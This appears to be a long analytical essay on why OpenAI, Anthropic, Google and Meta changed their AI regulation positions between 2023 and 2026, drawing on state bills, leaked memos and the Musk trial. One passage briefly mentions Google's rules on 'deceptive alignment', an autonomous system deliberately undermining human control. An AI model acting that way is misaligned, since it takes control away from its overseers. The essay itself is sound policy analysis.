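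Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). ThePrint reports that Meta made a similar complaint. The Markup also lists Microsoft among the large companies that opposed the bill and sent letters. Microsoft had proposed licences for highly capable models little more than a year earlier.

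Anthropic's position was more mixed. In July it offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and the legislature then adopted many of the changes Anthropic requested. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, without endorsing the bill, that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this".

One of Anthropic's main objections had been to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning state action against a developer before any harm has occurred. In the August letter, Anthropic (2024) called the original approach "too rigid, given the nascent state of AI technology" and preferred rules that require developers to write safety plans without dictating their contents. A year earlier, Amodei had asked the Senate for a form of pre-harm enforcement, a bar on releasing models that failed compulsory tests. Anthropic had therefore begun asking for milder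 rules several months before the election.

Judging by the letter, Anthropic's beliefs about feasibility had changed more than its beliefs about risk. Amodei still expected serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. But he had already told the Senate in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy, and he had still wanted compulsory tests. He now thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, so by his own estimates serious misuse could come before the rules did.

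Commercial interest could also explain Anthropic's position on the bill. Anthropic said the amended version placed "a feasible compliance burden" on companies like itself, and it already had the kind of safety plan that the bill would have required competitors without one to adopt.

Elon Musk gave the clearest support for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. He posted on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, and Fortune (2024) reported that he cited the risk to the public. His company, xAI, would have had to comply once it trained a large enough model, but it was also trying to catch up with rivals that had more to lose from the new duties.

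Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that a threshold based on size could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not accept OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

### Were they expecting Trump?

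OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a state safety bill, as the imaginary company did in the worked example, where opposition cut the probability of accommodation from 25% to 6%. The example was too simple in assuming that opposition would hardly please a Democratic administration. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had set out her concerns about the bill in a letter on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it, and Kwon cited both of them. If the likelihood of opposition under accommodation is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the final probability of accommodation is 12%, still the lowest of the four explanations.

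A company could also have been preparing for a Republican victory. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the 2023 executive order in which Biden told federal agencies to start writing rules for AI. Wiener cited this promise as a reason for California to act. The companies therefore had some idea of what a second Trump term would bring.

The evidence for such preparation is thin. The argument for leaving regulation to Washington predates the platform. In March, a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce told state senators that the federal government was already dealing with the issue (CalChamber, 2024). In his letter, Kwon praised Biden's order as "landmark" a month after the Republicans had promised to repeal it, which was unlikely to win favor with their candidate. Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, supported the bill.

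It is harder to rule out that a company asked for federal rules because it expected Congress not to pass any. Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time, and gave this as a reason for California to consider its own law. A company that shared his doubt but disliked regulation could oppose state rules and ask for federal ones instead, with little risk of getting them. A likely Republican victory would have reduced that risk further. Kwon's letter is consistent with this strategy, but equally consistent with a sincere preference for one national regulator.

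OpenAI opposed a patchwork of state laws and invoked China in both its August 2024 letter and its March 2025 submission to the Trump White House. It complimented Biden's executive order in the letter and opened the submission by quoting one of Trump's. OpenAI adapted its tone to the president, but it objected to state safety rules under both. Its 2024 letter opposed a single bill, and in 2025 it also asked for federal protection from state rules on frontier models in general.

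### January 2025

Several possible causes of the companies' 2025 positions arrived within about two weeks.

| Date in January 2025 | Event | Explanation it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Meta relaxes its content moderation | Accommodation |
| 13 | OpenAI publishes new policy proposals | A change to be explained |
| 20 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order | Accommodation |
| 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 | China race |
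| 21 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres | Commercial, accommodation |

Comparing a company's requests before and after this month cannot separate the causes. Suppose an analyst scores how much regulation a company asked for from 0 to 10, and the score falls from 8 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. The new president could account for all five points of the fall, or for only one, with money and China accounting for the rest. Collecting more statements from later in 2025 does not help, because all the causes were still present.

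Stargate shows how closely OpenAI's need for computing power was tied to its relationship with the president. Trump announced the project at the White House with Altman beside him.

OpenAI published its proposals a week before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have prompted them. But companies decide things well before they announce them, so the publication date does not show whether OpenAI drafted the proposals before the November election or in response to it.

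Separating the causes requires cases where one is missing. For example, Google and Meta could fund much of their AI development from existing profits, but they faced the same president and Chinese rivals as OpenAI. Decisions that AI risk and China could not have influenced can also help separate the causes.

### Meta's content moderation as a control

Meta's decision to loosen the rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram is one such case. Fears about dangerous models or Chinese developers give a company no reason to relax its rules on hateful posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pointed to "recent elections" when the company rolled back its hate-speech rules, according to the headline of a news report cited in a footnote to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If Meta changed those rules to suit the incoming administration,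 it was probably willing to adjust other positions for the same reason.

The control is imperfect because a company can also learn about its users' opinions from an election. Looser moderation also costs less, and Zuckerberg may have already disliked the old rules. Still, the timing makes accommodation a reasonable guess about Meta in general.

Accommodation explains very little about Meta's AI policy, however. Meta had sought lighter obligations in Brussels since 2022–23 and attacked SB 1047 in June 2024, so it had little left to change in 2025. Meta showed the clearest sign of accommodation of any of the companies on another subject, but its requests on AI changed the least.

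The evidence is weaker for OpenAI. Days after Meta's announcement, a reporter for The Information asked Chris Lehane, who led OpenAI's policy work, whether his company would follow. He pointed to a section of the forthcoming proposals that said models should be "politically unbiased by default" and that users should be able to set their own preferences. The Information ran the story under a headline about OpenAI's "Trump strategy". Republicans cared about political neutrality, but it is also an ordinary aim for a product with customers of every party.

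### The people who left OpenAI

A company's position can also change because different people decide it. In 2024 OpenAI lost its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two cofounders, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety with Sutskever, also left, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

Some of those who left OpenAI had favoured regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit early in 2024, supported SB 1047, partly because it would protect whistleblowers. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, announced his departure on 23 October, two weeks before the election, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Brundage attributed corner-cutting on safety partly to a gap between private and social interests, "which regulation can help reduce".

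Meanwhile, the company was hiring people with political experience, including Lehane and Ronnie Chatterji, an economist who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden and who took over Brundage's economic research staff. A company preparing mainly for a Trump presidency would probably have hired differently, though Chatterji's job was economics, not lobbying.

Turnover helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic drifted apart, because Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic. It is less convincing as the original cause. By his own account, Leike left because OpenAI's priorities had already changed. Meyer traces that change to the company's need for outside money, which led it to raise $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. On this reading, commercial pressure drove out the people most worried about risk, and their absence then made it easier for the company to oppose rules. Altman, who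 gave both Senate testimonies, stayed at OpenAI. The departures could have changed the advice he received, but they cannot explain his reversal as they might explain a shift in a whole department's views.

Wiener had made a similar argument for his bill. According to The Markup, he told legislators that compliance had to be mandatory because nobody could predict who would be running the companies in a few years, or how much pressure they would face to make a profit.

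### What the dates rule out

OpenAI, Google and Meta were all publicly opposing binding state rules by August 2024, so that opposition cannot have originated with Trump's administration. The China argument cannot have originated with DeepSeek's R1 either, because Kwon used it five months before the model's release. Chinese developers were already strong in open models by then. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Markup that three of the six best open models came from China, and he predicted that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed.

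Altman's reversal on licences is harder to date because it seems to have happened in two steps. In August 2024, while Biden was still president, OpenAI's main statement on regulation listed the federal measures it supported, and a licence was no longer among them. This counts against Trump as the cause of the first step. Altman openly rejected licences in May 2025, after the election, Stargate and R1, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which of them mattered.

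## Reasons given in public and in private

When the timing of a policy change does not show why a company made it, its leaders' explanations may help. They have given these mostly in interviews and announcements, and occasionally in messages to staff. A public reason is more believable if leaders also gave it in private. If their public and private reasons differ, the private ones are usually more reliable, because the speaker had fewer outsiders to please.

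### Missed opportunities and weapons

In March 2025, as OpenAI was sending the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, Lehane said in an interview about them that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity," according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. He described a "vibe shift" as people learned more about the technology, and said companies like OpenAI had "gotten pretty comfortable" with how they were releasing it.

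Lehane came close to claiming that AI had turned out less dangerous than people feared, but he was talking about products OpenAI already sold. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 was for systems approaching AGI, and two years of selling ChatGPT is weak evidence about how dangerous those systems would be.

Lehane's other comments to Axios fit the remaining three explanations. He said OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going", and that he had been at the White House the week before. He complained that dozens of state laws were creating uncertainty in the market. He also called copyright "a national security issue", an argument based on competition with China. Because his comments fit all four explanations, the interview cannot show which mattered most to OpenAI.

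A month earlier, Google had rewritten the principles for its own use of AI. Under the 2018 version, it would not build AI for weapons designed to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Fortune (2025) reported on 5 February that Google had removed this wording. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI* without mentioning the deletion. They pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. They also wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies now published their own frameworks.

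The geopolitical argument explains the change on weapons better than the change on surveillance. The old pledge ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms, and Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law. Military sales are another possible reason, as they were when OpenAI deleted its own ban thirteen months earlier. Google does not seem to have changed its position because it had become more confident that AI is safe. In the same post, it announced updated rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which now covered "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

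### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation when it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from September 2023. The policy originally consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, lists a commitment to pause development among the old terms. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that commitment in the new version.

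Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a roadmap of safety goals. It will grade its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political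 climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but the US federal government had not. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the top level of security against theft by foreign states as "currently not possible".

One executive stated the competitive reason more bluntly, telling TIME in remarks that Semafor quoted that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

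These reasons were convenient for Anthropic, because it was getting closer to the point where the old promises would become burdensome. On 10 February, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, saying openly that it wanted to restructure it before reaching the higher levels. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". The timing fits a company escaping a burdensome promise, but also one that learned, by trying to keep the promise, that it could not tell when the conditions had been met.

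Anthropic later made some changes in the other direction. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company's mission, the power to approve outside reviewers.

The RSP governs Anthropic's own conduct, so loosening it did not change what the company asked of governments. But the second reason given for loosening it is evidence of what Anthropic believed was feasible. By February 2026 the company thought federal safety rules were a long way off, though it still wrote that they were necessary.

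### Why Amodei had asked for less

In June 2026, as Anthropic began asking for binding federal tests, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company's earlier requests had been modest. He wrote that transparency laws, limits on chip exports and the collection of data on jobs were "not enough", but had "felt like all that was possible" politically. He also wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law written then could easily have missed the worst ones.

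He illustrated the second reason with the RSP. He wrote that a fixed list of safety requirements is likely to end up with minor items taking 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy when that happens, but changing a law is much harder. He said this was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

If Anthropic supported transparency laws because the stronger rules it wanted could not pass, its support was tactical. If it supported them because stronger rules would have been badly aimed, a transparency law was what it wanted at the time. Amodei seems to hold both views, since he also writes that transparency was "the right approach at that time".

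The record supports the second reason, doubt about the state of the science, better than the first, at least for 2024. California's legislature passed a stricter bill that year, and Anthropic had asked for changes that made it milder, which political impossibility cannot explain. Amodei had already given doubt about the science as a reason in his August 2024 letter to Newsom, so he did not invent it afterwards. His essay does not mention that he had asked the Senate for mandatory testing in 2023, when the science was even less mature. Either he changed his mind within about a year about how ready the tests were, or something else made him more cautious about asking for them.

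### Whether the leaders' stated fears fell

If the companies wanted fewer rules in 2025 because they had come to believe AI was less dangerous, their leaders' statements about catastrophe should have become milder by then.

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk did not sign it, but in March he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

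| Leader | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Signs the extinction statement | May 2025: good from AGI will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", but it will create new risks | September: promises to slow down |
| Amodei | Signs the statement. October: puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25% | August 2024: serious misuse perhaps within one to three years. September 2025: 25% chance that things go very badly | June: cyber risks have arrived, biological ones may soon follow |
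| Hassabis | Signs the statement | July 2025: declines to give a number, but calls the chance of catastrophe more than zero and probably not negligible | September: backs the slowdown |
| Musk | Signs the pause letter | March 2024: 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity. February 2025: 20% chance of annihilation | September: backs the slowdown |

None of the four shows a clear fall. Altman's tone changed the most, though he had already stressed the benefits in 2023. In November 2025, well into its campaign against state laws, OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic.

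No single percentage is strong evidence. Amodei and Musk gave them in conversation without explaining how they arrived at them, and they were not always answering the same question. An increase from "10–25%" to "25%" could reflect different wording rather than greater concern. Leaders may also exaggerate the danger, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can seem worth investing in. But that incentive existed throughout the period, so it should distort the size of the estimates more than the change in them over time.

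OpenAI's statement also weakens the company's case against strict rules, because it concedes the danger. Saying that the danger had passed would have helped its lobbying, so the concession is more credible than a reassurance would have been.

### Counting words at OpenAI

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) covers a larger sample of OpenAI's language. It counts how often certain words appeared each year in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, treating variants such as "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one word. The last row of the table is calculated from those counts.

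| Word | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Governance | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| "Governance" per 100 uses of "risk" | 16 | 5 | 3 |

The counts drop in 2025 mostly because they cover only seven months of that year. At the same pace, the full year would have produced about 340 uses of "risk" and 550 of "safe", about 12% and 20% below the 2024 figures but well above those for 2023. OpenAI was therefore writing about risk more in early 2025 than when Altman asked for licences. The word "governance", however, became rarer.

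The counts are too crude to show that OpenAI still worried about the technology but had lost interest in having anyone govern it, although they fit that explanation. Wilfley and colleagues report raw totals, which rise when OpenAI publishes more or longer articles. Comparing one word with another partly solves this problem, but 33 uses of "governance" could come from a handful of articles, and the word can also refer to a company's own board. Uses of "policy" peaked at 143 in 2017, years before OpenAI was lobbying on safety laws, because reinforcement learning researchers use the word for the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

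The study also had a different purpose, which was to find out whether OpenAI used the vocabulary of ethics. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of the 424 articles. They argue that "safety" had become a label for compliance and testing procedures. If so, a company could use the word "safety" more often even as it became less worried about the risks.

Altman's written statement to the Senate in May 2025 had only a short passage on safety. OpenAI was still discussing safety elsewhere, and used the word, in one form or another, 322 times on its website in the first seven months of that year. It said less about safety to senators at a hearing about winning the AI race, which is what accommodation predicts. However, a short statement on a set theme would leave out a great deal under any explanation.

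### Less fear or less hope

Judging by their leaders' statements, the companies probably did not make their 2025 requests mainly because they had come to see AI as less risky. Doubts about the feasibility of regulation are a more plausible explanation, but doubt that good rules can pass fits some companies, while doubt that rules would do more good than harm fits others.

The first doubt cannot explain what OpenAI did. A company that had only lost hope of getting a law would stop asking for one. OpenAI also fought a bill that was already passing, SB 1047, and asked the federal government for protection from state rules. To do that, it had to believe the rules would harm the public or itself. Altman's remark to Schatz about regulation going too far expresses a doubt of this kind, though he did not say what had changed his mind.

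Anthropic's statements fit the first doubt better. The company described federal action as slow but kept asking for it. According to Semafor, Amodei and Hassabis both suggested around the time of the new RSP that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. People who say this still want regulation, even if they do not expect it soon.

Companies also help create the political climate they cite as a reason for their positions. Lehane, whose job at OpenAI was to change public conversations about AI, told Axios that the conversation had changed, as though OpenAI had only observed it. The public mood that OpenAI cites to support its requests is partly a result of its own lobbying. Anthropic can cite a hostile climate more convincingly because it lobbied in the opposite direction in 2025.

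### Two memos from Amodei

In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei said the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich dictators. He called the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on" (The Decoder, *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that staying at the frontier without it would be "substantially harder". *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the plan an ethical reversal. Amodei had publicly argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

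The memo is good evidence of commercial pressure because it embarrassed Amodei, who wrote it. He had nothing to gain from telling idealistic employees that the company had put money ahead of a principle, unless it was true and they were about to find out. The memo shows that the need for capital could change what Anthropic did, even though the company presents itself as more cautious than its competitors.

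Amodei's memo is about whose money Anthropic would take, and he did not discuss what the company should ask of governments. He came closest when he warned that investors who might pay for later rounds would gain "soft power", which would make their future demands harder to resist. According to The American Bazaar, he wanted to resist any such demands.

Anthropic's policy requests became stronger after July 2025, although they should have become weaker if the need for capital had also softened them. Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, Amodei writes, and then asked for federal power to block a release. The RSP, which bound only Anthropic, did weaken. A company worried about falling behind would want this combination, because keeping a promise alone would put it at a disadvantage, while a law would also bind its competitors. A company that sincerely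 feared an unregulated race would want it too. The simplest commercial explanation, in which a company short of money asks for fewer rules, is the only one that is hard to reconcile with this sequence.

The second memo dates from early March 2026. The Pentagon had just announced that it would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei told employees that the administration's "real reasons" for disliking Anthropic included that the company had not donated to Trump, had not given him "dictator-style praise" and had supported AI regulation, "which is against their agenda". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes these passages from a copy that The Information published.

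This memo is directly relevant to accommodation because it shows that at least one chief executive believed the government was punishing his company partly for its policy positions. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI. Amodei wrote that Altman had given Trump the kind of praise he himself had withheld, but he was describing a competitor during a public quarrel.

Unlike the Gulf memo, this one was flattering to Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity" and that the public saw its people as heroes. He sent it to more than 2,000 employees, so he could hardly have expected it to stay private. Fortune (2026) reported that after it leaked, he apologised for the tone and said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements. He also said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". Writing in haste may have made him more candid, but anger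 may also have distorted what he wrote.

### Lehane's arrival at OpenAI

*The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, by Lapowsky, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI's policy team changed. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including former employees, lawmakers and Lehane's former colleagues. Many of the 18 asked not to be named.

Lehane worked in the Clinton White House, then helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat hostile politicians. He advised Altman as a consultant when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and joined OpenAI early the next year. By August 2024 he ran its global policy work. He replaced Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official who had led the company's approach to governments after ChatGPT appeared and sat behind Altman at the 2023 hearing. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI moved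 Makanju aside against her will. The company declined to comment on personnel.

Two former officials' recollections of the earlier approach help in judging how sincere the 2023 request was. A former Biden administration official thought Makanju "genuinely cared about AI safety". A former Obama administration official said Makanju was trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as "a constructive player". The second account suggests the testimony may have been partly a way to gain access. The two accounts are compatible, and neither official claimed to know what Altman thought.

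OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 surprised some of its longer-serving staff, who considered the bill fairly mild. A group of them signed an open letter supporting it in September 2024. Kwon, who had written the company's letter against the bill, told employees they were free to sign. The former employee said the policy team "had gone too far off leash". People at OpenAI disagreed about the bill even though they had much the same information about the technology, and the company took the policy team's position.

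OpenAI told Lapowsky that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took over policy. He was already at the company in another job, so he may have influenced that position, but this is unproven. There is better support for the view that he changed how hard OpenAI fought. In 2025, during the lawsuit over its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed it. One subpoena, to a lawyer at the group Encode, covered his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, the California transparency bill that Encode supported. Kwon called the subpoenas routine, and OpenAI said its legal team had issued them without Lehane.

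Lehane treats regulation at least partly as a matter of strategy. After New York's governor rewrote her state's AI safety bill to resemble California's, he praised her on LinkedIn and compared regulating AI to "a game of chess, not checkers". Yet a friend and former colleague told Lapowsky that Lehane has to believe in a fight before he joins it, and that he never works out what people want to hear and then says it. If that is right, simple accommodation is a poor explanation for his conduct. He has also kept close ties with leading Democrats, including Newsom, while working with the Trump White House.

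Lapowsky's reporting has the usual weaknesses of former employees' accounts. Those who disliked the change had more reason to leave and to talk, and much of the detail on SB 1047 comes from one former employee. Lapowsky also discloses that the article's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Encode. However, she quotes several people who admire Lehane, and they largely agree with his critics on the main point of his character.

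### What came out at the Musk trial

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company over its change from a nonprofit into a business. The trial in Oakland in April and May 2026 made some private documents public.

The best-known private writings are notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote for himself in 2017. In one, written while he was considering whether to accept Elon Musk's terms for a for-profit company, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported his testimony that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial.

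Brockman's notes are strong evidence that personal wealth mattered to at least one founder, but they were written too early to be more than weak evidence about the policy reversal. He wanted to be a billionaire six years before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, so the wish was compatible with asking for strict rules. A motive that was present all along cannot by itself explain a change, so the commercial explanation must also include something that grew between the notes and the reversal.

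Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company came to focus less on research and more on products, and that it broke up two teams that worked on long-term risks (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI needs enormous computing power, but she did not think OpenAI's mission necessarily did. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the founders created the for-profit company to attract talent and raise large sums. This testimony is about OpenAI's structure and safety practices. A company that cares less about safety research may also want fewer safety laws, but the witnesses did not draw that connection.

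Some of the testimony affects how much to trust Altman's stated reasons. Natasha McCauley, a former director who voted to dismiss him in 2023, told the court that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Asked whether he had always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there were times when he had not. Most honest people would have to say the same. McCauley had lost a bitter struggle with him, but she was describing what he told his own directors, who were entitled to the facts and better placed than senators to check what he said.

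Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed, and that it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict therefore did not settle what drove OpenAI. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

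Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled why OpenAI stopped asking for licences. Musk's two claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the court could have decided both by asking only whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity's assets.

### How much the private records can prove

Only Lapowsky's reporting and the March 2026 memo deal directly with what companies wanted from governments. The Gulf memo is about investors, and the trial was about OpenAI's structure. Because these last two contain the most damaging admissions, it is easy to give them too much weight on a subject they barely cover.

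An admission that harms the speaker is more credible than one that helps, because people seldom invent reasons to look bad. By that standard, the Gulf memo and Brockman's notes are the most credible sources. Anthropic's admission that it could not tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds also hurt the company somewhat, though it helped to justify looser rules. Lehane's interview, Amodei's essay and the March memo all served their authors' purposes. They may still be true, but the same words would probably have appeared even if they were not.

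The private records are also a biased sample. Musk is a competitor of OpenAI as well as a former donor, and his lawyers chose exhibits from a much larger body of documents because they made the company look bad. Employees leak what shocks them. A dull message in which an executive sincerely worried about badly written laws would be unlikely to reach a reporter. Private records therefore tend to make commercial motives look more common than they are. The records cited here also come almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Meta and Microsoft may look less calculating only because nobody has published their messages.

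None of these records shows an OpenAI executive privately discussing why the company gave up on licences. This absence is only weak evidence against the accommodation and commercial pressure explanations, because the trial was about something else.

A sincere private statement would not rule out money as the cause either, because an executive with a large stake in a company may come to believe that regulating it would harm the country. If Lehane's friend is right, Lehane sincerely opposes heavy regulation, but his sincerity reveals little about OpenAI. It would be more useful to ask why Altman, who had called for a licensing agency in 2023, put Lehane in charge of policy a year later.

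## Comparing companies and comparing governments

Most of the private records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but all the large developers leave a public record when legislators propose rules for them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft faced the same president, the same Chinese rivals and the same three proposals: a federal moratorium on state AI laws, a transparency bill in California and a stricter bill in New York. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and endorsed the California bill, while the other four did neither. The president and Chinese competition alone cannot explain that difference.

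### Three proposals in 2025

Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. OpenAI and Google argued that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and stifle innovation, while Anthropic said the country could not afford to wait for Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The Senate dropped the moratorium in July. By late August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

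California's SB 53, Wiener's second attempt after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, is a transparency law. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. Before passing the bill, legislators softened it by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The amended text is dated 5 September. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, and Newsom signed it later that month.

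The New York legislature passed a tougher RAISE Act than the one the governor signed. The earlier version would have barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. But New York's governor can seek amendments after a bill has passed. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December, after an advertising campaign against the bill that may have reached more than two million people.

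| Company | Federal moratorium | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For | Asked Newsom to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Pressed the governor to match California's law, according to a critic |
| Anthropic | Against | Endorsed the amended bill | No formal position; its policy chief criticised the bill |
| Google | For | Trade groups sought changes | Trade groups opposed it |
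| Meta | For | No position of its own; a trade group sought changes | Trade groups opposed it |
| Microsoft | For, through lobbyists | — | A trade group opposed it |

The critic is Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode whom OpenAI subpoenaed.

Much of the table relies on the positions of trade groups, through which a company can oppose a popular bill without signing anything. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded "no public stance" on SB 53 for both OpenAI and Meta. But OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A trade group's letter may not reflect what every member wants, so the entries for Google, Meta and Microsoft are less certain than those for OpenAI and Anthropic.

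Anthropic's dissent was also narrower than its reputation suggests. It did not back the RAISE Act in its strict form, and it endorsed SB 53 only after legislators removed the audits. In that endorsement, Anthropic said that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", a position close to OpenAI's since 2024. The two companies differed over what states should do in the meantime.

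### Why Anthropic differed

Meta's business model explains its position well. The trade groups that wrote to California's legislators wanted the bill to say that a developer is not responsible for a model someone else has substantially changed, which mattered most to Meta because its models were open. Business models don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions, because both companies sold access to closed models and needed outside capital.

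ChatGPT had far more ordinary users than Claude, so OpenAI had more to fear from state laws about children or consumer protection, which the moratorium would also have blocked. That may explain some of the companies' disagreement over the moratorium, but it cannot explain their disagreement over SB 53, which imposed the same duties on both.

Dependence on the government also doesn't explain the split well. OpenAI had launched Stargate at the White House and Anthropic had no comparable project, but Anthropic wanted federal business too. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, and in August Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Investors don't provide a simple explanation either, because Google owned a stake in Anthropic and supported the moratorium that Anthropic opposed.

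The remaining explanation is the beliefs of founders and staff. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and several of OpenAI's safety researchers joined them later. This is probably the best single explanation, but the comparison supports it less than it seems to, because only one company dissented and any other trait unique to that company would also explain the difference.

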